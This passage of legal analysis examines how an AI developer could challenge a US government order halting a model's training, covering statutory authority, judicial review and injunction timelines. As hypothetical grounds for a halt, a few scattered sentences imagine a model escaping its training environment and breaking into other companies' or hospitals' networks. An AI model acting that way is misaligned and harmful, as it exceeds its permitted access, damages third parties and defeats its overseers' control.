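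Kavanaugh's approach would help the government, though perhaps not under every statute. He described IEEPA as a law that directly and expressly concerns foreign affairs. Export control law also fits that description. A law about domestic industry fits it less well, and exempting any statute an official used for a security reason from the clear authorization requirement would go much further.

### No deference to the agency's reading

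Between 1984 and 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They can still give weight to an agency's interpretation, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. An interpretation that Commerce first adopted in the week of a halt order would get very little weight.

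This helps a developer that loses at the first step of the major questions test. The developer now has to show only that its reading of the statute is better than the agency's, whereas before 2024 it had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable.

The change has limits. Some statutes expressly leave a judgment to the executive branch, with phrases such as "as he shall deem necessary". A court then decides how far the discretion extends and doesn't second-guess choices within it. Commerce could also argue that the old deference survives for export controls, because *Loper Bright* relied heavily on the APA's instruction that courts decide questions of law, and Congress has exempted export controls from that part of the APA. The developer would answer that judges were interpreting statutes long before the APA was enacted in 1946, which the Supreme Court also emphasized in *Loper Bright*.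 The developer seems to have the better argument, but Commerce's isn't frivolous.

The end of *Chevron* may also make some justices less worried about broad statutes. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, quotes Kavanaugh's view that *Chevron*'s end has helped to "substantially" mitigate concerns about Congress delegating too much.

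### A president acting without a statute

If a president halted a training run without relying on any statute, the closest precedent would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the steel seizure case. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the Constitution let him act because the army needed steel.

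A judge denied the companies a temporary restraining order on April 9. A second judge granted them a preliminary injunction on April 29. The court of appeals stayed the injunction the next day, so the government kept the mills almost without interruption. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2. The companies won in 55 days, which was remarkably fast for a final decision but would be too slow for a developer with 40 days of training left.

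Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurrence than on Justice Black's majority opinion. The concurrence sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

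A president halting AI training in December 2026 would probably be in the uncertain middle. Several bills that would grant this power are pending, which doesn't mean Congress has rejected it. The government could also argue that a halt is milder than a seizure, since the developer keeps its chips, its staff and its partly trained model. Still, the president would be telling a private company how to run its business without a law authorizing it. That is fairly close to what Truman did, and he could cite a war as justification.

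### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he deems necessary for national defense. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. A 2018 law extended them to September 30, 2025, so an official relying on them in December 2026 would need to identify a later renewal.

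The government could plausibly use the act to stop a single run indirectly. If the military needed a large amount of computing power immediately, the government could order a data center to do the military's work first, and the developer would lose the use of its chips. This would be close to the act's ordinary use, so a court might not see a major question. Officials rationed metals under the act in the 1950s and used it in 2020 to keep scarce medical masks in the country.

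An order that left the chips idle would be very different, because allocating something normally means deciding who gets it, and nobody would get the chips. The government could reply that the act lets the president set conditions on the use of facilities, and that it defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. But President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which sought oversight of the largest training runs, used the act only to make developers report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If two administrations that paid close attention to AI never found a power to stop training in the act, a court would wonder why a later order should go so much further than a reporting requirement.

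An industry-wide cap would be even harder to defend because it would prevent the development of a civilian technology under a law meant to ensure the production of defense goods.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA's wording fits a halt order better than it fit tariffs, because the act includes the verbs "prevent or prohibit" and the government wouldn't have to read "regulate" broadly to cover a halt. The six justices in the majority in the tariff case gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the act allows. IEEPA also reaches further than export control law in some respects. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, already cover some cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the June directive notes.

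IEEPA limits what the president may prohibit. It covers dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A training run by an American company in an American data center may satisfy neither condition.

Government lawyers would look for a foreign interest, such as a foreign company that owned the data center or leased the chips, or a foreign customer who had paid in advance for the model. The act's phrase "any interest" is broad. They would also need a foreign threat, such as another government's plan to steal the weights. If officials were worried because the model had broken out of its training environment, the threat would be domestic.

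The act's protection for informational materials would be another problem. In September 2020 a federal judge relied partly on it to block a ban on new TikTok downloads, hours before the ban was due to start. Training a model isn't the same as distributing a video app, but a developer would argue that model weights are information. The Harvard essay also describes a 2019 emergency declaration on foreign threats to communications technology as a poor fit, because the declaration targets imports from adversaries.

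IEEPA could support an order against a run with substantial foreign ownership or a foreign client. It would be a weak basis for a cap that applies to everyone, because the government would have to find a foreign interest in each run.

### Export control law

The Export Control Reform Act has the clearest text supporting orders to a single company. The government has sent companies "is informed" letters for years, so an order restricting the export of one developer's model weights probably wouldn't be an extraordinary claim of authority. The June 2026 directive went further by treating the use of a model as an export. An order stopping an entirely domestic training run would go further still, because there would be no export to license.

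The act also gives Commerce a less familiar power that applies even when nothing crosses a border. Commerce can control Americans' activities relating to specific nuclear devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or foreign military intelligence services. The government could argue that this covers training a model able to design a biological weapon. The word "specific" makes that argument difficult, because a general-purpose model on day 60 of training isn't connected to any particular weapon. The argument would be stronger if the developer were training a specialized biology model and officials had evidence that someone meant to use it for a known weapons program.

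A cap on all large training runs would face the strongest major questions objection under this act, because it would make the agency that licenses exports the regulator of domestic AI research.

### One run or the whole industry

The government's best argument for an order against one run is that agencies routinely make such decisions. All five cases, from the eviction ban to the tariffs, involved policies that affected an industry or millions of people. An order that stops one company for two weeks, after an incident documented in the company's own logs, looks more like an order withdrawing a single unsafe product.

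The developer would answer that the doctrine depends on how much power the government claims, not on how much it has used so far. If a statute lets an agency stop this run because the model might become dangerous, it lets the agency stop every run by every developer. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in the eviction case when it asked whether the government's reading would also let health officials require free grocery deliveries to the sick.

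The agency's reasons would therefore matter. A court would probably not treat an order responding to a particular break-in as a major question, because most training runs don't involve a break-in. It might well treat the order as one if the agency's reason was that the model is becoming too capable, since that reason has no such limit. Even in the break-in case, the agency would need statutory language that covers training, and none of the three candidate statutes obviously has it.

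If the order caps training computation, the developer, rather than the government, has the easier argument. No agency has ever limited how much computation a private company may use to train a model. The power would let a trade or defense agency control access to a whole technology, and Congress is still debating whether to establish such control.

The government could say that a cap binds only a handful of companies, while the rule in *NFIB v. OSHA* covered 84 million workers. That is a fair point, but the effects would spread to chipmakers, data centers and every business waiting for the next model. The government could also argue that the danger is so great that Congress must have wanted someone to be able to respond. Roberts has already answered that argument: "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine."

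The government's best chance of defending a cap would be an agreement with China or another country to limit training. Presidents have their own constitutional power to negotiate with foreign governments, and Gorsuch accepts that the doctrine may apply with less force where the two branches' powers overlap. *Dames & Moore* would be a useful precedent because it upheld a presidential order that carried out an international settlement. But Congress had long accepted such settlements, and it has no comparable history with limits on computing. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also held that a president can't turn an international obligation into binding domestic law on his own. Even with an agreement, the government would be much safer asking Congress to approve it.

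## Which court hears the challenge, and what may it review?

A developer that thinks Congress never authorized a halt order will usually challenge it in federal district court, which can review the order under the APA. Some statutes instead send challenges straight to a court of appeals. If the order comes under export control law or from the president personally, the developer can't use the APA and has to show either a constitutional violation or a much more blatant legal error than the APA requires.

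### Is the order final?

Section 704 of the APA lets a person challenge "final agency action" when no other court remedy is adequate. Under a two-part test from a 2016 wetlands ruling, reproduced by FindLaw, an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

A binding order to stop training tonight should meet both conditions. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sackett v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). An Idaho couple had filled part of their lot with dirt and rock to build a house. The EPA decided the lot was a protected wetland, ordered them to restore it and refused them a hearing. By the government's account, they risked penalties of up to $75,000 for each day they waited for the EPA to sue. The justices unanimously held that the couple could go to court immediately. The EPA's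 offer to discuss the order informally didn't make it tentative.

An agency might try to avoid review by calling its order a ten-day pause pending an investigation. The developer would answer that it loses those ten days whatever the investigation finds, and most judges would probably agree.

A phone call asking the developer to pause is harder to challenge because it imposes no legal obligation. A court therefore has no final action to review, even if the developer feels it has no real choice. A developer that wants to preserve its right to sue should ask for the demand in writing.

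### District court or court of appeals

In an ordinary APA case, a developer can sue where it is based, where the main events occurred, or in Washington, D.C. A San Francisco company could therefore choose between at least two courts. A single district judge would hear the case and could take testimony if the sworn statements conflicted.

By contrast, a challenge to an FAA order, such as the 737 MAX grounding, must go straight to the D.C. Circuit or the appeals court for the challenger's home region under 49 U.S.C. 46110. That court has exclusive jurisdiction and must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. It can suspend the order for good cause.

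An appeals court works from the agency's record and doesn't hear witnesses. For an order issued at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the record might be a letter and a few pages of test results. Such a short record could help the developer, because the agency generally can't defend its decision with reasons it thought of later.

Neither the Export Control Reform Act nor IEEPA appears to send this kind of challenge directly to an appeals court, so a developer in December 2026 would probably start in district court. If a new AI statute left the question unclear, the developer could file in both courts. A court without jurisdiction can transfer a case, but even a few days' delay would matter with 40 days of training left.

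### Orders from the president

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president isn't an agency under the APA, and it applied that rule in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) to the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The Defense Secretary had recommended the closure, an independent commission had agreed, and President George H. W. Bush had approved the commission's list. Opponents claimed that the secretary and the commission had violated the procedures in the base-closure statute.

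The challengers lost on every point. The recommendations weren't final, because they had no direct effect until the president approved them. The APA didn't cover his approval. The Court also held that a president who exceeds a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. Because this statute didn't limit his reasons for approving the list, judges couldn't review how he used his discretion.

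Congress could therefore weaken a developer's rights by having the Commerce Secretary recommend a halt and the president order it. If the president only told Commerce to use its own powers, the APA would normally apply. Donohue notes that lower courts limit *Franklin* to cases in which the president has final responsibility for the step that directly affects people.

Under *Dalton*, a president who halts a training run may be harder to challenge if he cites a broad statute than if he cites none. Citing no statute leaves him open to the constitutional challenge that defeated the steel seizure, while citing one makes the dispute statutory. But the Court assumed in *Dalton* that judges could still hear some claims that a president had violated a statute, and its 2026 tariff decision depended on whether IEEPA granted the claimed power at all. A developer could probably still argue that the cited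 statute doesn't grant the power to halt training, even if it couldn't dispute how wisely the president had used that power.

In practice, the developer would sue the official who carries out the order, as the steel companies did when they sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer.

### Appealing inside the agency first

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), a developer suing under the APA must first appeal to a more senior official within the agency only if a statute expressly requires it, or if an agency rule requires it and also suspends the agency's decision during the appeal.

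This helps a developer that has to stop immediately. Unless Congress has required internal appeals by statute, an agency has to choose between keeping the halt in force and making the company spend a month on those appeals.

The developer should still be careful about formally asking the agency to reconsider. Under an older rule repeated in *Darby*, such a request can make a final order non-final while the agency considers it. A company that requested reconsideration on Saturday and sued on Monday might therefore have sued too early. Informal talks are safer, as *Sackett* shows.

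When the APA doesn't apply, judges have more discretion to require an internal appeal first. Commerce has an appeal process for export decisions, but an appeal doesn't suspend the decision unless the official hearing it agrees. A developer challenging an export-based halt would have to persuade the judge that this process was too slow to be useful.

### What remains without the APA

Congress has excluded export control functions from APA review, so a developer challenging a directive like the one in June 2026 would need an ultra vires claim, a constitutional claim, or both. In an ultra vires claim, which judges developed before the APA existed, the developer would argue that an official acted wholly outside the power given by statute.

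The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard this claim is to win under the export statute. Commerce had blacklisted a Chinese spinning mill for using forced labor. The mill argued that the blacklist provision covered threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights abuses. That argument would have been respectable under ordinary review, but the court refused a preliminary injunction.

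The court required the mill to show three things:

- Congress had not expressly barred judicial review of the claim.
- The mill had no other way to get review.
- The agency had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition that was "clear and mandatory".

The mill failed the third requirement. The statute lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry it out, unless another law prohibits the action, and nothing clearly prohibited this one. The court also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned national security and foreign policy. The D.C. Circuit had taken the same approach eleven days earlier in *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), where the company challenged being held strictly liable for helping others break export rules.

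Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the test in similarly narrow terms in *NRC v. Texas*. Texas and a landowner had challenged a licence for a private nuclear waste site, arguing that the NRC had no power to license one. The Court thought they were trying to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument" as an ultra vires claim, and compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. It said that an ultra vires claim is unavailable if a statute provides adequate review.

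Suppose Commerce used the export statute to halt a domestic training run. The developer's most natural argument, that training isn't an export, would be strong under ordinary review. It might fail as an ultra vires claim, for the same reason the mill's did. Commerce would cite the "any other action" clause and argue that nothing in the statute forbids halting a run.

The developer would do better to rely on specific limits in the statutory text. If Commerce used its emerging-technology power, as it did in June, the developer could point to the required interagency process and the exclusion of informational materials. A court would still have to find that Commerce had clearly violated those limits.

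The end of *Chevron* deference mainly helps developers under ordinary APA review, so it has widened the gap between that review and an ultra vires claim. A judge hearing an ultra vires claim still asks whether the agency's mistake was extreme.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the strict test applies. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reported that at least two legal experts thought the NRC ruling could limit challenges to illegal executive action. A Lawfare contributor writes that the government has since urged the strict test in disputes over federal unions and a $100,000 visa payment, but argues that the test applies more narrowly. Plaintiffs sometimes win. Just Security counted 176 cases raising ultra vires claims by the end of July 2026 and listed a ruling against President Trump's plan for a White House ballroom among the successes.

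### Is training a model a form of speech?

A developer could argue that a halt order violates the First Amendment. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics student, wanted to publish encryption software and export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The panel objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no judicial review. The June 2026 letter had much the same features.

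Despite its reputation, *Bernstein* never became binding precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to communicate ideas.

Developers have a reasonable case for extending this protection to training. They select the data, decide how the model should answer and sometimes publish documents about the values they want it to have. These choices resemble those an editor makes when compiling a book. A halt also prevents the model from producing any text later, and courts have long been suspicious of laws that restrict speech by restricting the tools for making it, such as a special tax on newspaper ink and paper.

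However, people read source code, while model weights are billions of numbers that even their creators can barely interpret. Nobody receives a message during the training run, and the developer doesn't know exactly what the model will say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Barrett wondered whether decisions that a company leaves to an AI system express any human's views. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared, at that stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

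Even if training counted as speech, a safety-based order would have a good chance of surviving. When a rule targets what code does rather than the ideas it expresses, courts generally ask whether the rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. An order issued after a model broke into another company's computers would probably pass that test, but an order with no end date, based on vague fears, might not.

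The claim is much stronger if officials ordered the halt because they dislike the model's political answers or want to punish the company for criticizing them. The developer then wouldn't need to prove that training is speech, because its criticism clearly is. Anthropic made a retaliation claim in its supply-chain litigation, which a later section covers.

### Due process and compensation

Due process is probably the best constitutional claim against a safety-based order when the agency offers no prompt hearing. Courts can also hear it despite some broad limits on judicial review. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A statute barred review of his decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit heard the company's due process claim and ruled in its favor.

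Ralls won the right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but not the right to keep the wind farms, and the ruling came almost two years after the order. A developer that wins on due process may similarly get only a hearing, after which the agency can issue the same order again.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The closest case began in 1942, when the government closed nonessential gold mines, hoping that the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The owners sued for compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government had taken nothing, since it had never occupied the mines. A developer seeking compensation for chips idled by a halt order would face the same objection.

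The developer could still argue that the restriction went too far. Courts assess that claim by weighing the financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested and the nature of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer would have a very weak case against a halt of a few weeks to prevent harm, and a better one against a permanent ban on a finished model that had cost billions of dollars.

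A takings claim is nearly useless for restarting a halted run, because the normal remedy is money. To seek more than $10,000, the developer would have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can't hear a claim while the developer has another suit pending on substantially the same facts, so the developer might have to finish its challenge to the order before filing the takings claim.

### Evidence the developer cannot see

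If an agency says that its reasons are classified, judges usually do what the court did in *Jifry* and read the secret material without showing it to the challenger. The government typically files a public version for the developer and a classified supplement for the judge. Even a lawyer with a security clearance has no automatic right to see the supplement.

Some statutes expressly allow courts to consider classified evidence. IEEPA lets the government submit it to the judge alone. Donohue notes that the law on foreign terrorist organizations requires courts to consider whether the public record or classified information supports a designation.

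Under the due process minimum set in *Ralls*, the developer should get the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. How much this helps depends on the accusation. If officials say the model broke into a hospital's network, the developer can check its own logs. If they say a foreign spy is about to steal the weights but won't reveal how they know, the developer can do little except describe its security and ask the judge to be skeptical.

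Judges can also decide the case without the secret evidence. When TikTok challenged the law that could force its sale, the government submitted classified material, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 using only the public record, a choice Justice Gorsuch welcomed. An agency defending its order should therefore make as much of its case as possible in public.

The developer can ask the court to seal its own secrets, such as training methods and unreleased test results. Sealing would keep them from competitors but not from the government's lawyers.

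### When someone else sues

If the developer decides to negotiate, another company may want to sue. To have standing, it would have to show that the order caused it a concrete injury that a court ruling would probably fix.

A customer that has lost a working product has a good argument. Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June directive, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A customer waiting for a model still in training has a weaker claim because nobody knows whether the finished model would meet its needs, though a signed contract with a delivery date would help.

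A cloud provider loses money every day the run stops if its contract charges the developer only for the computing time it uses, but it may have no injury yet if the developer has to pay anyway. Investors usually can't sue just because their shares have lost value, since courts regard that loss as the company's injury.

These outsiders also have to show that the run would probably restart if they won, because a court can't make the developer resume training. *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) helps them. The Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules for carmakers because removing the rules would predictably lead to more sales of gasoline cars. Customers of the developer would have a much easier case if it said publicly that it wanted to resume.

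A statute may bar outsiders from suing even if they have standing. The APA allows suits by a "person" harmed by agency action, but the Hobbs Act, which sends some agencies' orders directly to appeals courts, requires a "party". In the waste case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that sending comments to the NRC did not make Texas a party. The Court left open whether an informal proceeding might require less to become a party. An AI statute with the same wording would make it hard for customers to challenge a halt order, since an order served on one company on a Friday evening gives nobody else a chance to join the agency's proceeding.

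## How quickly can a court suspend a halt order, and how quickly can that be reversed?

A federal judge can suspend a halt order within a day or two of the request, but in the closest real cases relief came three to six weeks after the government's order. An appeals court can undo the judge's ruling within a day, before it has decided who is likely to win. The agency can also issue a new order. A developer with 40 days of training left could therefore win its first hearing and still finish months late, or not at all.

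### The Rule 65 timetable

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs temporary restraining orders (TROs) and preliminary injunctions in federal trial courts. A developer served with a halt order at 5 p.m. on Friday can file its complaint electronically over the weekend, along with a request for a TRO, a motion for a preliminary injunction, and sworn statements from its engineers and finance staff. Federal courts generally have a judge available for emergencies, though a judge who gets the papers on Saturday night may prefer to hear from the government on Monday before ruling.

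The rule allows a judge to grant a TRO before the government knows about the request. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, sworn facts must show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. The developer's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and the reasons the court shouldn't require it. A developer would struggle to meet the second condition, because the Justice Department is easy to reach and secrecy would serve no purpose. The developer's lawyers would do better to call the department on Friday night and ask for a hearing on Monday.

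The judge can extend a 14-day TRO once, for another 14 days if there is good cause or for longer if the government agrees. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the government can ask the judge to dissolve the TRO before it expires, on two days' notice or less if the judge allows.

The developer may also have to post security, usually a bond, to cover the other side's losses if the TRO or injunction was wrongly granted. In suits against the government, judges often require only a token amount or none. In March 2025 President Trump told agencies to demand security more consistently. A leading AI developer could afford a large bond, but a judge would find it hard to set the amount, since the government's concern is a dangerous model, not a financial loss.

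When a developer asks for a preliminary injunction in the federal district court in Washington, local rules give the government seven days to respond. The developer can normally get a hearing within 21 days if it explains why it needs a quick decision. No rule sets a deadline for the judge's decision after the hearing. The judge can also combine the hearing with the trial and go straight to final judgment. That might suit a dispute about whether a statute covers training, because neither side would need much evidence.

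### Suspending the order itself

Under section 705 of the APA, a reviewing court can also postpone the date an agency's action takes effect, or "preserve status or rights" until the case ends, to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. Such a stay suspends the halt order itself, whereas an injunction is an order to officials, who risk contempt if they disobey.

Companies often ask for both, and judges apply much the same test to each, which the next section covers. Judges have stayed orders that had been in force for weeks, but the government could argue that a court can't "postpone" a halt order that has already taken effect. That reading would make the provision useless against any order that applies immediately.

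Section 705 also lets a court attach conditions. A judge worried about both sides' arguments could let the run continue but leave in place a ban on releasing the model, or require the developer to keep the run disconnected from the internet. Such a compromise would be much easier to accept if officials feared the finished model rather than the training itself.

Since section 705 isn't available against an export-control halt, a developer facing one would have to ask for an injunction under Rule 65.

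### Revolution Wind in 2025

The closest match to halting a costly training run is probably the halt of Revolution Wind, a 65-turbine offshore wind farm project near Rhode Island, half owned by the Danish company Ørsted. On August 22, 2025, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), part of the Interior Department, ordered it to stop all work at sea. BOEM mentioned national security concerns but did not explain them.

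In its *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Stay Pending Review* (2025), Revolution Wind said that the project was 80% complete, that it had spent or committed about $5 billion, and that the delay was costing it more than $2 million a day. The specialized ships it needed were scarce and had other bookings. The company asked for relief by September 22.

Before suing, the company sent letters and asked for meetings. On September 3 it gave notice that it would sue unless BOEM withdrew the order, and got no reply. It filed suit on September 4 and moved for a stay and an injunction on September 5.

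According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Revolution Wind, LLC v. Burgum*, the government responded on September 12, seven days after the motion, and the company replied on September 18. Judge Royce Lamberth held a hearing at 11 a.m. on September 22, the deadline the company had given him, and granted both the stay and the injunction that day. He called the government's position the height of "arbitrary and capricious action", according to E&E News' *Judge reverses Trump order halting Revolution Wind*.

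The company obtained relief 31 days after the order and 18 days after it sued. By then, on its own figures, it had lost over $60 million. Trying to negotiate first was reasonable, since a deal could have been quicker than a lawsuit, but the company had only 40 days of training left, too few to spend 13 on negotiation alone. It could have prepared its lawsuit while negotiating.

### Five suspensions in December 2025

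On December 22, 2025, BOEM suspended work on five wind farms for 90 days, with the option to extend. The five were Revolution Wind (by then 87% complete), Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind, Vineyard Wind off Massachusetts, and Empire Wind and Sunrise Wind off New York. BOEM cited new classified information about national security risks, including radar interference. This time it relied on a regulation that allows suspensions necessary for national security or defense, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026).

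Dominion Energy, which owns the Virginia project, sued the next day. It asked for a TRO on December 29, and the judge denied it, according to the National Wildlife Federation (2026). But he ordered the government to give him details supporting its radar claims, according to The Maritime Executive's *Revolution Wind Receives Court Injunction Against Trump's Stop-Work Order* (2026). Dominion got its injunction on January 16.

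Revolution Wind waited until January 1 to challenge the new order and still won first. It added the order to its existing lawsuit, so the case went back to Lamberth, who already knew the project. On January 2 he gave the government six days to respond and set a hearing for January 12. The government gave him its classified evidence on Saturday, January 10. The company filed its reply on Sunday, and he accepted it the same day and ruled for the company at Monday's hearing. The comparison suggests that having a judge who already knows the facts may save a developer more time than filing a few days earlier.

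The company had a ship until February 22 and needed at least 41 days to finish installing turbines, according to Newsmax's *D.C. Judge Blocks Trump Order Halting Wind Farm Project* (2026). The ruling came on January 12, exactly 41 days before the ship was due to leave. The last turbine didn't go up until September 2026, seven months after the supposed deadline, so missing it evidently didn't stop the project. A judge deciding an emergency request has to rely on forecasts like this one, and an AI developer's forecast of its losses from a halt could prove just as wrong.

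All five projects had injunctions by February 2. Four judges issued them, two appointed by President Biden, one by President Reagan and one by President Trump. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Five for Five* (2026) reports that all of them ruled from the bench and relied only on the APA. They found problems with the government's reasoning:

- The claimed danger came from turning blades, but BOEM had stopped construction and let finished turbines keep turning. One judge called this "irrational".
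- BOEM had waited about a month after the military briefed it before issuing the orders.
- The orders were nearly identical, with little sign that BOEM had considered each project separately.
- Officials had been unwilling to discuss measures that might reduce the risk.

The government had argued that courts owed it almost complete deference on national security. Lamberth accepted that BOEM could suspend work on national security grounds, but only in emergencies and with "demonstrated findings of particularized harm" that a smaller step couldn't prevent.

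An AI agency could easily make the first mistake. If it halted a new model's training because the model might help hackers, while equally capable models stayed on sale, a judge would ask the same question that arose about construction and operation in the wind cases. But a developer would lack one of the wind companies' best arguments. They could show that BOEM had abruptly reversed course after the government had reviewed their projects for years, with the military involved, and approved them, and after they had spent billions of dollars relying on those approvals. An agency halting a training run usually wouldn't be reversing an earlier approval.

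The developer would have a better argument about legal authority, because an agency halting a training run would lack a regulation like BOEM's, which at least mentioned suspensions. None of the judges decided whether the offshore leasing statute allowed BOEM's suspensions.

### How long relief took in other cases

Courts ruled faster in 2020 on bans of two Chinese apps. On Friday, September 18, the Commerce Department announced bans on WeChat, a messaging app, and on new downloads of TikTok. Both were due to start on Sunday, though Commerce later gave TikTok another week. WeChat users had sued in August, and a judge in San Francisco blocked the WeChat ban on September 19, mainly on free speech grounds. In October an appeals court refused to suspend her ruling. TikTok sued in Washington on the day of the announcement and won an injunction on September 27 from Judge Carl Nichols, the Trump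 appointee who also ruled for Empire Wind.

The 2021 cases were slower. On January 14 the Defense Department listed Xiaomi, a phone maker, and Luokung, a mapping company, as Chinese military companies, which would soon bar Americans from buying their shares. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the evidence against both companies too weak. He granted Xiaomi an injunction on March 12, three days before the ban on buying its shares began, and granted Luokung one on May 5 in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense* (2021).

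The table counts days from the government's action. The wind dates come from the Clearinghouse docket, the National Wildlife Federation and Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Offshore Wind* (2026).

| Case | Government action | Days to filing | Days to first ruling | Days to first effective relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat | September 18, 2020 | Already in court | 1 | 1 |
| TikTok | September 18, 2020 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
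| Xiaomi | January 14, 2021 | 15 | 57 | 57 |
| Luokung | January 14, 2021 | About 50 | 111 | 111 |
| Revolution Wind, first order | August 22, 2025 | 13 | 31 | 31 |
| Revolution Wind, second order | December 22, 2025 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| Empire Wind | December 22, 2025 | 10 or 11 | 24 | 24 |
| Coastal Virginia | December 22, 2025 | 1 | Between 7 and 21 (TRO denied) | 25 |
| Vineyard Wind | December 22, 2025 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
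| Sunrise Wind | December 22, 2025 | 15 | 42 | 42 |

In the first four cases, the government had announced a restriction that would start later, and the judges ruled before it caused the main harm. The wind orders took effect immediately. Three of the six rulings on them came more than four weeks after the order, though the median time from lawsuit to ruling was only about 16 days. A developer facing an immediate halt can shorten the wait by suing promptly, and it should tell the judge by what date it needs a decision and why.

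These figures probably make courts look faster and friendlier to companies than they are. Companies sue when they think they can win, and every company in the table won. Some others negotiate instead of suing. BOEM also stopped Empire Wind in April 2025, and officials lifted that order after a month of lobbying and reported deal-making, according to Canary Media's *Revolution Wind's stop-work order has been lifted*. Anthropic likewise negotiated its way out of the June 2026 directive. The Chinese spinning mill that challenged its place on Commerce's blacklist asked for an injunction and lost.

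Cases without emergency relief take much longer. In January 2025 President Trump halted all new federal approvals for offshore wind. A judge struck down that policy in December, and the government did not drop its appeal until June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Drops Its Appeal in Wind-Lease Pause Suit* (2026).

### The government's appeal

If a judge suspends a halt order, the government's fastest response is to ask for a stay pending appeal, which would restore the halt during the appeal. The government normally has to ask the trial judge first, but it can go to the appeals court within hours if that judge refuses or is too slow. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the appeals court considers whether the government is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies.

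A temporary restraining order (TRO) is harder to appeal than a preliminary injunction, because appeals courts usually leave such short orders alone. They make exceptions when a TRO has the effect of a preliminary injunction, as the Supreme Court did in April 2025 when it suspended one. A TRO therefore gives a developer some protection from an appeal, but not much if the order would let the developer finish the most important part of the halted run.

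The wind cases are a poor guide to how quickly an injunction can be reversed, because the government never pursued an appeal. It had 60 days to challenge the September 2025 injunction and let the deadline pass (Connecticut Public, 2025). In February 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said he would "absolutely" appeal the new injunctions (*Trump administration to appeal offshore wind court rulings*, Offshore, 2026), but his department let those deadlines pass too. Grist reported that a senator leading talks on a permitting bill had made letting them pass a condition of resuming the talks. A former Interior lawyer told Grist he would have expected an appeal if the security concerns were real. If he is right, a government truly alarmed about an AI model would be much more likely to appeal, and to do so the same day.

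### Administrative stays

An appeals court can impose an administrative stay while it considers whether to grant a stay pending appeal. Justice Barrett (2024) wrote in *United States v. Texas* that an administrative stay reflects a "first-blush judgment" about whether leaving the lower court's ruling in force or briefly suspending it would do more harm. Unlike a stay pending appeal, she wrote, it doesn't usually reflect a judgment about who will win.

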